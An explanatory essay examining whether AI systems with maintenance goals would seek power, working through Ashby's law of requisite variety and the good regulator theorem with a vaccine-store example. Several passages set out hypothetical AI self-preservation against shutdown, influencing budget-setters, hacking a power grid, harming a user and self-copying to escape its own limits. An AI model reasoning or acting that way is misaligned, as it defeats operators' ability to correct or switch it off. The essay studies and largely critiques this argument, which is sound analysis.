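# Do AI maintenance goals lead to power-seeking? Requisite variety and the good regulator theorem

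## What is a maintenance goal, and why might it lead to power-seeking?

A maintenance goal is a goal of keeping some variable within an acceptable range over time. A thermostat has one, and so does a program that keeps a website online. Two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, seem to show that success at such a goal depends on how many responses an agent has and on its model of what it regulates. Together they suggest that a capable AI with a maintenance goal would do better the more of its surroundings it understood and controlled, even though the goal looks modest because success leaves the world much as it was.

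In agent programming, a maintenance goal is to keep some condition true, while an achievement goal ends when the agent reaches some state. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a Mars rover. The rover drops the achievement goal of performing a science experiment once the experiment is over, but it has to maintain enough battery charge for the journey back to base "indefinitely". Maintenance goals also differ from maximizing goals. An agent that makes as many paperclips as possible can always improve its score by making one more, whereas body temperature has a right level. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, argues that this makes maintenance goals safer than maximization, because too much is as bad as too little and an agent whose variables are all in range can rest.

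Maintenance goals come in several strengths. van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. If φ stands for "the variable is in range", then ◇φ (eventually φ) is an achievement goal and □φ (always φ) is a maintenance goal. A time-limited version, φ U ψ, requires φ only until some other condition ψ becomes true, such as an operator ending the task. In a reactive version, □(¬φ → ◇φ), the agent waits until the variable leaves its range and then brings it back. The concern is with the unlimited form, □φ, because no event ever releases the agent from it.

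### The vaccine store

Suppose an AI runs a vaccine store and must keep the stock between 2 and 8 °C indefinitely. It reads the thermometers, operates the cooling equipment, orders parts and pays the electricity bill. Many events can upset the temperature, and the table lists examples, from those in the room to those far away.

| Disturbance | How it reaches the temperature | A response inside the store | A response at the source |
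|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening | Warm air comes in | Run the compressor longer | Limit who may enter, and when |
| Hot day | Heat passes through the walls | Chill the store the night before | None |
| Power cut | The compressor stops | Switch to a battery | Gain a say in how the grid shares out power |
| Supplier failure | A worn part has no replacement | Keep spares | Gain influence over the supplier |
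| Budget cut | Money for power and repairs runs out | Use less electricity | Influence the people who set the budget |
| Decision to switch the AI off | Nobody operates the equipment | Leave a simple thermostat running | Prevent the decision |

The entries in the last column get more troubling from top to bottom, but those in the column beside it don't. Even shutting down the AI won't necessarily warm the vaccines if something else takes over the cooling.

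Much of the vocabulary for such a system comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956). The temperature of the stock is the essential variable, Ashby's name for a quantity that must stay within limits. His examples were mostly biological. A mouse survives an encounter with a cat if its essential variables are still within the limits of life afterwards. The acceptable range, here 2 to 8 °C, is the band. A disturbance is an event that would move the temperature out of the band if nothing counteracted it. The regulator is the part of the system that responds to disturbances, here the AI and the equipment it operates. Variety is the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. If each row of the table counts as one possibility, the disturbances have a variety of six, or about 2.6 bits. A compressor that is either on or off has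 a variety of two, or one bit.

Some disturbances need no response. Thick insulation can limit the warming from a hot afternoon to a fraction of a degree without any action by the AI. This passive absorption is called buffering. Ashby's example was the tortoise, whose shell reduces the effect of various blows and bites to almost nothing. He contrasted it with a fencer without armour, who must watch the opponent closely and parry every thrust. How much the store can rely on buffering matters a good deal, because insulation gives an AI no reason to watch or influence anyone.

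A regulator that does respond can act before or after the temperature has moved. A thermostat that starts the compressor when the air reaches 6 °C is error-controlled, because it receives information about the hot day only through the warming itself. An AI that reads the forecast and chills the store overnight is cause-controlled. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrated the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production if the blood cools. But when ice-cold air passes over the animal, the temperature in the brain rises without falling first, because the nervous system has sensed the cold at the skin. They called error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", since some variation must remain for the regulator to react to. This inferiority may not matter for the vaccine store, because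 a temperature that varies between 4 and 6 °C, though imperfectly regulated by their standard, fully meets a pharmacist's requirements.

Their standard was entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a set of outcomes is. Suppose the store's log shows only whether each hour was in or out of the band. If every hour is in, the entropy is zero. If one hour in a hundred is out, it is about 0.08 bits, and if half are out, it is one bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Entropy measures only steadiness, so a store that stayed at 20 °C all year would also score zero. Ashby illustrated the same idea with a choice between two water-baths. After a day of similar disturbances, he would buy the one whose temperature record gave him no information about what had happened to it.

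The remaining terms come from the mathematics of decisions over time, in which an agent receives a numerical reward in each period and acts to maximize the expected total. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "run the compressor above 6 °C, and use the battery if the mains fail". The store's reward could be 1 for each hour in the band and 0 for each hour outside it. Pihlakas suggests a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target, summed over several objectives. With a target of 5 °C and a weight of one, the penalty would be 1 for an hour at 6 °C and 9 for an hour at 8 °C. The horizon is the length of time over which rewards count, and a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes each period count for less than the one before. At 0.99 per day, a day one year from now counts for about 2.5 per cent as much as today.

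A maintenance goal can turn into a maximizing one if the agent maximizes the expected number of hours that the temperature stays in the target range. Even when the temperature is right, the agent can still increase that number until the temperature is certain to stay in range the whole time, so it can nearly always find one more precaution to take.

### Ashby, Conant and the homeostat

W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House hospital in Gloucester and became one of the chief theorists of cybernetics. In March 1948 he completed the homeostat, a machine built from Royal Air Force bomb-control gear. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. When someone pushed a magnet out of place, the currents between the units changed until all four magnets returned to the centre. If the machine's settings made it unstable, it switched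 to others at random until it became stable. The homeostat thus implemented a maintenance goal in hardware, and it met that goal by changing its own settings, without influencing whoever pushed the magnets. Ashby demonstrated it in 1952 at the ninth Macy conference, where, according to the University of Illinois Archives, he met Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon. He taught at the University of Illinois from 1960 until he retired in 1970. That year he published a joint paper with Roger Conant, an information engineer at the same university, in Chicago, who later edited Ashby's writings as *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981).

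### The argument in five steps

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, including power. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who developed the thesis, reasoned mainly about agents that maximize some measure of value or choose the best means to their ends. The law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem, both from cybernetics, seem to offer a separate argument for the same conclusion that would apply even to an agent whose only goal is to keep a refrigerator cold.

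1. Holding the variable steady takes at least as much variety of response as the disturbances bring, after buffering has absorbed its share. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. An AI that can only switch a compressor on and off has no answer to a power cut.
2. The regulator also needs a model of where the disturbances come from. The support for this is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, although the theorem concerns the system under regulation, and distant causes such as a budget committee are already a stretch.
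3. Over an unlimited time, every possible disturbance matters. A flood with a chance of one in a thousand each year is negligible for one season's work, but over a thousand years the chance of at least one such flood is about 63 per cent.
4. The agent therefore gains by modelling and controlling more. Each further source of trouble that it can predict or suppress lowers the failure rate, meaning the chance per period that the temperature leaves the band.
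5. That gain is an incentive to seek power, including power over the people who could stop the agent. The manager who may switch the AI off is one more source of disturbance.

No author seems to have stated all five steps as a single argument. The argument combines claims held by different people, some of whom dispute its other steps.

When AI safety writers use requisite variety and the good regulator theorem, they usually apply them to humans. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites both among the limits on people's ability to control advanced AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) list four conditions for being in control: requisite variety, the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and sufficient agreement between the goals of a system's parts. Both works treat people as the regulators, and AI as either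 the system they have to regulate or a source of disturbances. This is a reason to doubt that people can control AI, but it doesn't imply that an AI would seek control.

Step 4 is also ambiguous about what "control" means. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they state that this need not involve control over other things. By that definition, an AI with a good battery is in control of its store during a power cut, even though it can't control the grid. Steps 1 to 3 support a need for control in this sense, but step 5 requires control over the things and people that cause the disturbances.

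Some people argue for the later steps without relying on Ashby. *There is only one goal*, by Freestone, describes a fear common among alignment researchers about an AI that manages someone's schedule and must never double-book it. The AI must stay switched on to do this, so it protects itself; it needs energy, so it hacks the power grid; and it might kill its user to prevent a change of goals. This closely resembles steps 3 to 5, applied to an ordinary maintenance task. Freestone shares the worry about highly capable AI but thinks this reasoning is backwards. Anything that fails to perpetuate itself disappears before it can pursue a goal, so on this view self-preservation comes first and the schedule second. If that is right, the maintenance task contributes little to the danger, because any other task would lead to the same behavior.

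*Values and control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more general version of the claim in step 4. It claims that having any value implies a preference for as much control as possible over oneself and the world, with one exception: an overwhelming preference for limiting one's interaction with the world. This is plausible when control has no downsides, but the post leaves open what happens when it does.

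In an exchange beneath Pihlakas's post, a commenter imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. The target is bounded, yet the AI could still raise its chance of success from 99.99 to 99.9999 per cent by building a fortress around the bin. Suppose the AI is also "lazy", meaning that it finds every action mildly unpleasant, so the fortress isn't worth the effort. It could then rent a server, copy its own code without the laziness, and have the copy build the fortress. Pihlakas agreed that this could happen but argued that making the copy would still have a downside, because the original agent would remain answerable for what the copy did. Pihlakas also argued that an agent with several objectives would stop adding to the walls once its effort was worth more elsewhere. Neither doubted that the walls would add a little certainty, but they disagreed about whether anything in the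 agent's goals would outweigh that gain, which a designer can partly control.

*Instrumental convergence without agency* argues that needing resources does not by itself make a system seek power. According to the essay, anything that persists requires a stored recipe, a supply of resources and some means of repair, and bacteria meet these requirements as well as any AI would. Predicting whether a system will also find it best to gather more resources or resist shutdown requires a theory of how it chooses its actions. The essay derives its requirements from constructor theory, a contested programme in physics, but the distinction between needing resources and seeking power does not depend on that theory. A mechanical thermostat needs electricity as much as an AI does, and the need alone gives it no tendency to seek control of the grid.

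## What does the law of requisite variety prove?

The first step of the argument depends on the law of requisite variety, which Ashby derived from a simple game. The proof requires little more than counting.

### The table game

The disturbance, D, and the regulator, R, play a game on a table that both can see. D chooses a row, then R, knowing the row, chooses a column. The cell where the two meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is the target, such as *a*. In Ashby's first table, with three rows and three columns, R can always get *a*, *b* or *c*, whichever is the target. In a larger table, with five rows and four columns, R can still always get *a*, but can't get *b* if D chooses the third row, and is helpless if the target is *c*. A regulator that can always produce one outcome may therefore have little ability to produce others, and so little power.

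The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column of the table. So if R keeps making the same response, every change in the disturbance changes the outcome. R can get the same outcome in two rows only by using a different column for each. With three columns, one outcome can therefore cover at most three rows, so nine rows need at least three outcomes. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of rows divided by the number of columns.

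In bits, the division becomes a subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes for the essential variable, then

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Suppose the disturbances have a variety of 10 bits, or 1,024 possibilities, and the essential variable is allowed to vary by 2 bits, or four outcomes. R then needs at least 8 bits, or 256 responses. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety". He conceded that the law is trite in simple cases. For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law would be more useful for very large systems, where people can't intuit the answer.

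Ashby also stressed that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It is a fact about rectangular tables, much like the fact that four objects can form a square and three can't. No new device or more intelligent AI could overcome the law as long as the table stays the same. But an engineer can often change the table, for instance by insulating the store.

### Insulation and the bacterium

Insulation breaks the rule against repeated outcomes, because different disturbances then have the same effect even if R does nothing. Suppose each outcome can appear up to k times in a column. One outcome can now cover k times as many rows, and the inequality becomes

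V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where K is the base-2 logarithm of k. Imagine that the vaccine store faces eight levels of heat from outside, a variety of 3 bits. The insulation is good enough that neighbouring levels have the same effect on the stock, so it absorbs 1 bit. The compressor is either off or on, which gives the AI 1 bit of response, and running it lowers the temperature by 4 °C.

| Level of outside heat | Stock with compressor off | Stock with compressor on |
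|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 °C | 1 °C |
| 3 or 4 | 7 °C | 3 °C |
| 5 or 6 | 9 °C | 5 °C |
| 7 or 8 | 11 °C | 7 °C |

The AI can keep the stock at 5 or 7 °C by leaving the compressor off at levels 1 to 4 and running it at levels 5 to 8. The law allows no fewer than two outcomes, or 1 bit of variation, since 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. To hold the stock at exactly 5 °C, the AI would need a compressor with four settings that cool by 0, 2, 4 and 6 °C. But 5 and 7 °C are both in the band, so the pharmacist has no reason to pay for one. A wide band reduces the variety that the AI needs, just as insulation does.

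Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), call K the buffering term. They warn that an often-cited stronger version of the law, in which a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, does not hold in general. Ashby included the term in 1956, but his slogan leaves it out, and so do some recent applications to AI. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which treats cybernetics as a foundation for designing AI agents, gives the inequality without K and concludes that a regulator with fewer states than its environment can't neutralize all disturbances. By that reasoning, the store would need eight settings to keep a constant temperature, when four are enough.

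Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons. It has only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. Its surroundings are far more varied, yet blind movement is normally enough to bring it to a favourable place. Ashby's homeostat found stability in a similar way, by switching settings at random. The bacterium is a counterexample to the stronger version of the law but not to the inequality with K. It manages with two actions because they suit a great many situations and a wrong move is usually not fatal. A vaccine store can't rely on trial and error to the same extent, because a spoiled batch can't be recovered.

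### Counting the right differences

Having enough responses doesn't guarantee success, because the law's minimum depends only on how many responses there are, not on what they do. Suppose a supplier delivers a heater by mistake, and it raises the temperature by 4 °C instead of lowering it. The AI still has two settings. By running the heater at levels 1 to 4 and leaving it off at levels 5 to 8, it can reach the law's minimum of two outcomes, but those outcomes are 9 and 11 °C, which are both too warm. A weak compressor that cools by only 1 °C also has two settings, but the AI can't use them to get fewer than four outcomes.

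Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, also call the law necessary but not sufficient. Their version counts two states of the environment separately only if they require different responses. At levels 1 and 2 the compressor must be off, since running it would cool the stock to 1 °C. At levels 5 to 8 it must be on, and at levels 3 and 4 either setting will do. The eight levels of heat therefore count as only two states, and a compressor with two settings has enough variety.

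*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) notes that what the law requires in real applications depends largely on how disturbances are counted. If the pharmacist insisted on a temperature constant to a tenth of a degree, many more differences in the weather would require different responses, even though the weather itself would be the same. It is therefore risky to infer what a regulator needs from the complexity of the world. Heylighen and Joslyn do this when they advise maximizing variety because possible disturbances are unlimited, but an unlimited number of disturbances may call for only a few different responses.

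A regulator can also have enough variety in total but have it in the wrong place. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe two rooms, each with a thermostat that is either on or off. If the rooms need heat independently, the thermostats must be able to switch independently too. A heater with four settings in one room and a broken heater in the other would have the same total variety, 2 bits, but one room would stay cold. They show that, in general, a system must match its environment at every scale, from small details to large coordinated actions. An army of ants, for example, can make a huge variety of small movements but can move a large object only if the ants coordinate.

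A system must also respond quickly enough. Chin and colleagues point out that a heating system can be powerful enough for a blizzard and still fail because it measures the temperature only once a year. They also distinguish between intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, and effective variety, which is what it will do. Only effective variety counts towards Ashby's law. If a heater's controls never let it run at full power, its effective variety is lower than its intrinsic variety. Similarly, an AI that has a backup generator but never starts it is no better at keeping vaccines cold than an AI without one.

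### Entropy and Shannon's correction channel

The counting version treats a daily disturbance and a very rare one alike. Ashby also gave an entropy version, which accounts for how often each disturbance occurs. H(D), H(R) and H(E) are the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome. H(R|D) is the average uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known, and other conditional entropies are defined the same way. The rule against repeated outcomes becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof has three steps.

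1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides equal the joint entropy of the disturbance and the response.
2. H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R), by the rule just given.
3. H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E), because knowing the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average.

Together these give

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)],

and buffering again subtracts K from the right-hand side. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) identifies the expression in square brackets as the mutual information between the regulator and the disturbance, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Responses therefore help only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance. Suppose the eight levels of heat are equally likely and the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to run the compressor. It has 1 bit of response, but its responses contain no information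 about the heat. With 1 bit of buffering, the law now requires at least 2 bits of variation in the temperature, and the table gives 2.5. If the AI follows the sensible policy instead, the variation falls to 1 bit.

The entropy version has its own weakness, because it gives little weight to rare failures even when they are severe. If the temperature leaves the band on one day in a thousand, a daily record of "in" or "out" has an entropy of about 0.011 bits. A regulator that ignored this danger would look almost perfect by Ashby's measure, even though that one day could ruin the entire stock.

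Ashby wrote in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) that he noticed only after finding the law that it was related to Theorem 10 in Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon imagined an observer who can see both the message a transmitter sends and the version that arrives, and who sends corrections to the receiver over a separate channel. If that channel's capacity equals the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the original message, suitable coding can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. If the capacity is any lower, this is impossible. Suppose a source sends 1,000 binary digits a second and one in a hundred arrives wrong. The corrections take 81 bits a second, even though there are only about ten errors a second, because the receiver has to learn where the errors are.

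In Ashby's comparison, the noise corresponds to the disturbance and the correction channel to the regulator. The message is constant, so its entropy is zero. It follows that the regulator can't regulate more than it can transmit. One of Ashby's exercises applies this to a ship. The bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. Ships normally manage with this, which suggests that the gusts, traffic and shoals they need to respond to bring no more than about 6.3 bits a second of disturbance. A heavy hull absorbs many smaller disturbances by itself.

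*What is a Systems Approach?* describes the law as a restatement of Shannon's Theorem 10, but the law corresponds only to the first half of the theorem. Shannon proved that correction is impossible with too little capacity and possible with enough. The second result relies on the receiver's ability to correct any digit once it knows where the error is. An AI controlling a store's temperature may lack a comparable ability. It may know exactly how hot the day will be but be unable to cool the store because it has only a heater.

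### How much can feedback add?

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), asked how much a controller gains by observing a system before acting on it. Engineers call control without observation open-loop and control with observation closed-loop. The answer, which Touchette and Lloyd stated more exactly in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), is that each bit of information can improve on blind control by at most one bit:

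ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C).

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the action it chooses. ΔH(closed) is the fall in the system's entropy, in bits, when the controller observes the system before acting. ΔH(open) is the largest fall that any fixed action could produce without observation, over all possible starting probabilities. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action, which measures how much the controller has learned about the state.

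The proof treats closed-loop control as a set of blind control problems, one for each sensor reading. A reading reduces uncertainty about the state by I(X;C) bits on average. The controller then applies a fixed action for that reading, which can remove at most ΔH(open) more. The definition of ΔH(open) has to cover all starting probabilities because a reading can change the probabilities of the states considerably.

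Suppose the stock is equally likely to be at 5 or 9 °C, and the compressor can either do nothing or cool it by 4 °C. Without a thermometer, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because the stock ends up at 5 or 9 °C if the compressor does nothing and at 1 or 5 °C if it cools. With an accurate thermometer, the controller cools the stock only when it is at 9 °C, and the result is always 5 °C. The reading provides 1 bit of information, and the controller removes 1 bit of entropy. If the thermometer shows the wrong one of the two temperatures one time in ten, a reading provides only about 0.53 bits of information. The controller then removes only about 0.43 bits of entropy, because wrong readings sometimes leave the stock at 1 °C and sometimes at 9 °C.

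Some actions can reduce the entropy without any measurement. If the stock rests against a large mass of material that melts at 5 °C, it will tend towards 5 °C from either side, provided the material has not all melted or frozen. The same passive process works for many starting temperatures, so the controller doesn't need to know which one it faces. This gives a large ΔH(open) in the inequality, which plays much the same role as buffering does in Ashby's inequality. In a chaotic system, small differences grow at every step, and a blind controller may be unable to stop the uncertainty from increasing. To keep such a system in place, the controller has to gain at least as many bits of information at each step as the growth adds in uncertainty. A vaccine store is easier to control because it drifts slowly towards the outside temperature and small differences tend to fade.

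A controller can fall short of the bound by using its information badly. Suppose the temperature varies around the target, and the thermometer adds random errors with a third of the temperature's variance. If both follow a normal distribution, one reading provides 1 bit of information. By Touchette and Lloyd's formulas, a controller that corrects by the full measured deviation removes only 0.79 bits, because it also responds to the thermometer's errors. With the same thermometer and compressor, a policy of correcting by three-quarters of the measured deviation removes the full bit.

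The bound concerns information about the state of the system, which for the store can come from a thermometer among the vials. The controller doesn't need to know whether the warmth came from an open door or a failed power station, although a controller that responds only to errors can't be perfect. More information about the current temperature stops helping once the controller can remove as much entropy as the task requires. No controller can remove more entropy than the system had to begin with, and a pharmacist who accepts both 5 and 7 °C doesn't need to remove all of it.

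### What the law leaves out

The proof does not depend on R wanting to win. It applies to an AI, a thermostat and a regulator that acts at random, because it only relates the number of responses to the number of outcomes. Ashby said that his book took goals as given from outside, either by biology, as with a cat that must stay dry, or by a designer, as with a refrigerating room that must stay cold. A designer can use the law to work out what a successful regulator needs. But the law gives no reason to expect that a regulator without enough responses, such as a compressor with too few settings to keep the stock cold, will try to get more.

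Ashby added a third party, C, who decides which outcome R should aim for. If R is a perfect regulator and obeys C, then C has complete control over the outcome, whatever D does. In the store, C could be the manager who sets the temperature or decides to switch the AI off. A more capable AI would then increase the manager's control. The last step of the argument for power-seeking instead treats the manager as one more disturbance for the AI to counteract. The law holds in both cases, so it can't show which of them describes a given AI. That depends on how the AI chooses its actions, particularly whether it treats a new instruction as a change of target or as a threat to the old one.

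## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

The second step of the argument for power-seeking, that a regulator needs a model, relies on the good regulator theorem. But Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker than the title of their paper. They showed that the best regulator of a certain simple kind always responds to the same state in the same way, and a regulator can do that without anything most people would call a model.

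The paper has still been influential. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* introduces it for an anthology of foundational papers in complexity science, and Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) counts more than 1,700 citations.

### The setup and the theorem

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, meaning everything outside the regulator that affects the outcome. In Conant and Ashby's airport example, S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which is a function of the other two, Z = ψ(R, S). The regulator can't control p(S), the probability of each state, so a designer can choose only p(R|S), the probability of each action in each state.

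Conant and Ashby first defined a good regulator as one that keeps the outcome within a set G of good outcomes, whatever the disturbance. A hunter, for example, succeeds if the shot hits the pheasant whatever the wind, the light and the angle of flight. Conant and Ashby then mentioned two other measures of success, the root-mean-square size of the outcomes and their entropy. They chose entropy for the proof because it works even for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. The proof therefore defines an optimal regulator as one that minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), and makes no further use of G.

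The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's actions R are a function of the system's states S. That is, R = h(S), so the regulator takes the same action every time a given state occurs. "Simplest" means only that the regulator doesn't randomize unnecessarily.

### The proof

The main lemma is that if an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂ in the same state s, both actions must lead to the same outcome. Suppose they led to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. A designer could then make the regulator take one action slightly more often in state s and the other slightly less often, choosing the direction that makes the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal. This would lower the entropy of the outcomes, which is impossible because an optimal regulator already makes that entropy as low as it can be.

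Harwood explains why a more unequal split lowers the entropy. Let λ be the total probability of z₁ and z₂. Then

H(Z) = g(λ) + λH(Z′) + (1 − λ)H(Y),

where g(λ) is the uncertainty about whether the outcome is one of these two, H(Z′) is the uncertainty about which of the two it is, and H(Y) is the uncertainty among all the other outcomes. Moving probability from z₂ to z₁ leaves λ and H(Y) as they were, so only H(Z′) changes, and it falls as the split becomes less equal. If one outcome is three times as likely as the other, for instance, it is about 0.81 bits instead of 1.

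The lemma still allows randomness that makes no difference to the outcome. If the vaccine store had two identical compressors, the AI could toss a coin every morning to decide which to run. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulator unnecessarily complex. They simplify it by choosing one of the equivalent actions in each state and giving it a probability of one. The outcomes stay the same, so their entropy does too. The regulator now has exactly one action for each state, and this gives the mapping h, which completes the proof.

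### A store with three kinds of weather

Suppose a third of days are cool, a third warm and a third hot, and the AI can leave the compressor off or run it at half or full power.

| Weather | Stock with compressor off | Stock at half power | Stock at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 5 °C | 3 °C | 1 °C |
| Warm | 7 °C | 5 °C | 3 °C |
| Hot | 9 °C | 7 °C | 5 °C |

The AI uses half power on warm days and full power on hot days, but on cool days it tosses a coin between off and half power. The stock is then at 5 °C on five days in six and at 3 °C on the other. This gives an entropy of 0.65 bits, as in an example of Harwood's with the same probabilities. Since 5 °C is already the more common outcome, the AI can lower the entropy by choosing "off" more often on cool days. The entropy falls to 0.41 bits if it chooses "off" on three cool days out of four, and to zero if it chooses "off" on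 all of them.

The best regulator therefore turns the compressor off in cool weather, runs it at half power in warm weather, and runs it at full power in hot weather. Anyone who looked at the compressor's setting could work out the weather. In this sense the regulator mirrors the system, and examples like this make the paper's title plausible.

Now suppose the store stands above cold groundwater, which a pump can use to bring the stock to 5 °C in any weather. With the pump off, the stock reaches 7, 9 or 11 °C, depending on the day. The best regulator always keeps the pump on. Its mapping (cool → on, warm → on, hot → on) is a function of the state, so the regulator still counts as a model by Conant and Ashby's definition. But its action carries no information about the weather, and a pump without a switch would do equally well. Harwood doesn't think it makes sense to call such a regulator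 a model.

### The title and the result

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as a model of a system if the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h". This mapping can merge many states into one, as it does for the pump, so it needn't be one-to-one. They chose this definition after having trouble with the word "model". They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They then tried "isomorphism", which in mathematics usually means a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, but found that it also had many definitions. They conceded that an author might seem able to make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions.

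Conant and Ashby drew much bolder conclusions than this definition allows. They wrote that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory" and that the brain must model its environment. But the proof covers only regulators without needless randomness. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this limit, and Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also point it out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Even for those regulators, the proof establishes only that the action depends on the state in a fixed way, possibly a trivial one.

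The theorem also counts a regulator as "good" if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, even if that outcome is harmful. Suppose the store's compressor is weak, so that whatever the AI does, the stock stays at 5 °C on cool days and reaches 9 °C on hot days. The AI can choose between the two temperatures only on warm days. In spring, 50 per cent of days are cool, 20 per cent warm and 30 per cent hot. Choosing 5 °C on warm days then gives an entropy of 0.88 bits, and choosing 9 °C gives 1 bit, so the optimal regulator protects the vaccines. In summer, 30 per cent of days are cool, 20 per cent warm and 50 per cent hot. The two entropies are swapped, so the optimal regulator lets the stock warm to 9 °C on days when it could have kept it cold.

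This example also shows that the best mapping can depend on how often each state occurs. Conant and Ashby recognized this, writing that if the statistics of the system change slowly, the mapping has to change with them. Harwood writes that the frequencies make no difference to the best regulator. That is true for the stores with the three-setting compressor and the groundwater pump, which can reach 5 °C in any weather, but not for the store with the weak compressor.

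Some writers still take the original paper's title at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, rejects the idea that the theorem could show a machine to be conscious, but it grants "entirely" that a regulator must contain a model and gives the thermostat as an example. Others are more sceptical. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds the original paper inspiring but describes its premises as very unlikely to hold in real-world settings. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes criticism of the theorem's loose definitions and names the internal model principle of control theory as the rigorous result that fills a similar role.

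### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) tried to find out what it would take to make the title of Conant and Ashby's paper true. He raised two main objections. First, Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that receives some information about a disturbance, but their proof gives it the complete state of the system. Second, "model" means only that R is a function of S, so a regulator that copied its input straight to its output would count as one.

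The objection about information is easier to answer. Let X be what the AI observes, such as the readings of twenty thermometers. If X is enough to determine S, the proof still works, and the theorem now has some content. The AI must respond the same way to any two sets of readings that imply the same state. It therefore behaves as if it had worked out the state and then ignored the readings. But it need not do this internally, since a long list matching readings to responses could produce the same behaviour. *Has anybody used quantification over utility functions* also notes that some optimal policy first builds a model, but there may be far simpler optimal policies that don't.

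Often the observations leave some doubt about the state. The AI then has at best a posterior distribution, P(S|X), which gives the probability of each state given its observations. For this case, Wentworth replaced minimizing entropy with maximizing expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The best action then depends on the observations only through the posterior. If two weather services word their forecasts differently but both imply a 60 per cent chance of a hot day, the AI has no reason to respond to them differently.

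So far, nothing forces the regulator to contain a model. Wentworth's main result adds a delay. The regulator first observes X and stores some information about it, M. Later it receives further data, Y, and chooses its action using only M and Y. Wentworth lists four conditions under which M must be a model in a much stronger sense:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
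2. Information arrives at more than one time, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from the earlier data until it decides.
3. Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
4. The later data can present many different decision problems. For any two observations that lead to different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best action differs.

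The theorem is that M must then be equivalent to the posterior distribution over the system's states. The regulator can encode the posterior in any way, but two observations produce the same M if and only if they lead to the same posterior.

The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth condition. Suppose the AI reads a forecast each evening and has to decide the next morning whether to hire a backup cooler. Without the cooler, a hot day would spoil £1,000 worth of vaccines. Hiring it is worthwhile if the chance of a hot day, multiplied by £1,000, is more than the price. The forecast gives the chance of a hot day as 10, 20, 60 or 90 per cent.

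If the price is always £300, the AI should hire the cooler when the chance is 60 or 90 per cent, and not when it is 10 or 20. It can decide in the evening, store one bit ("hire" or "don't hire") and forget the forecast. This bit is more an instruction than a model of the weather.

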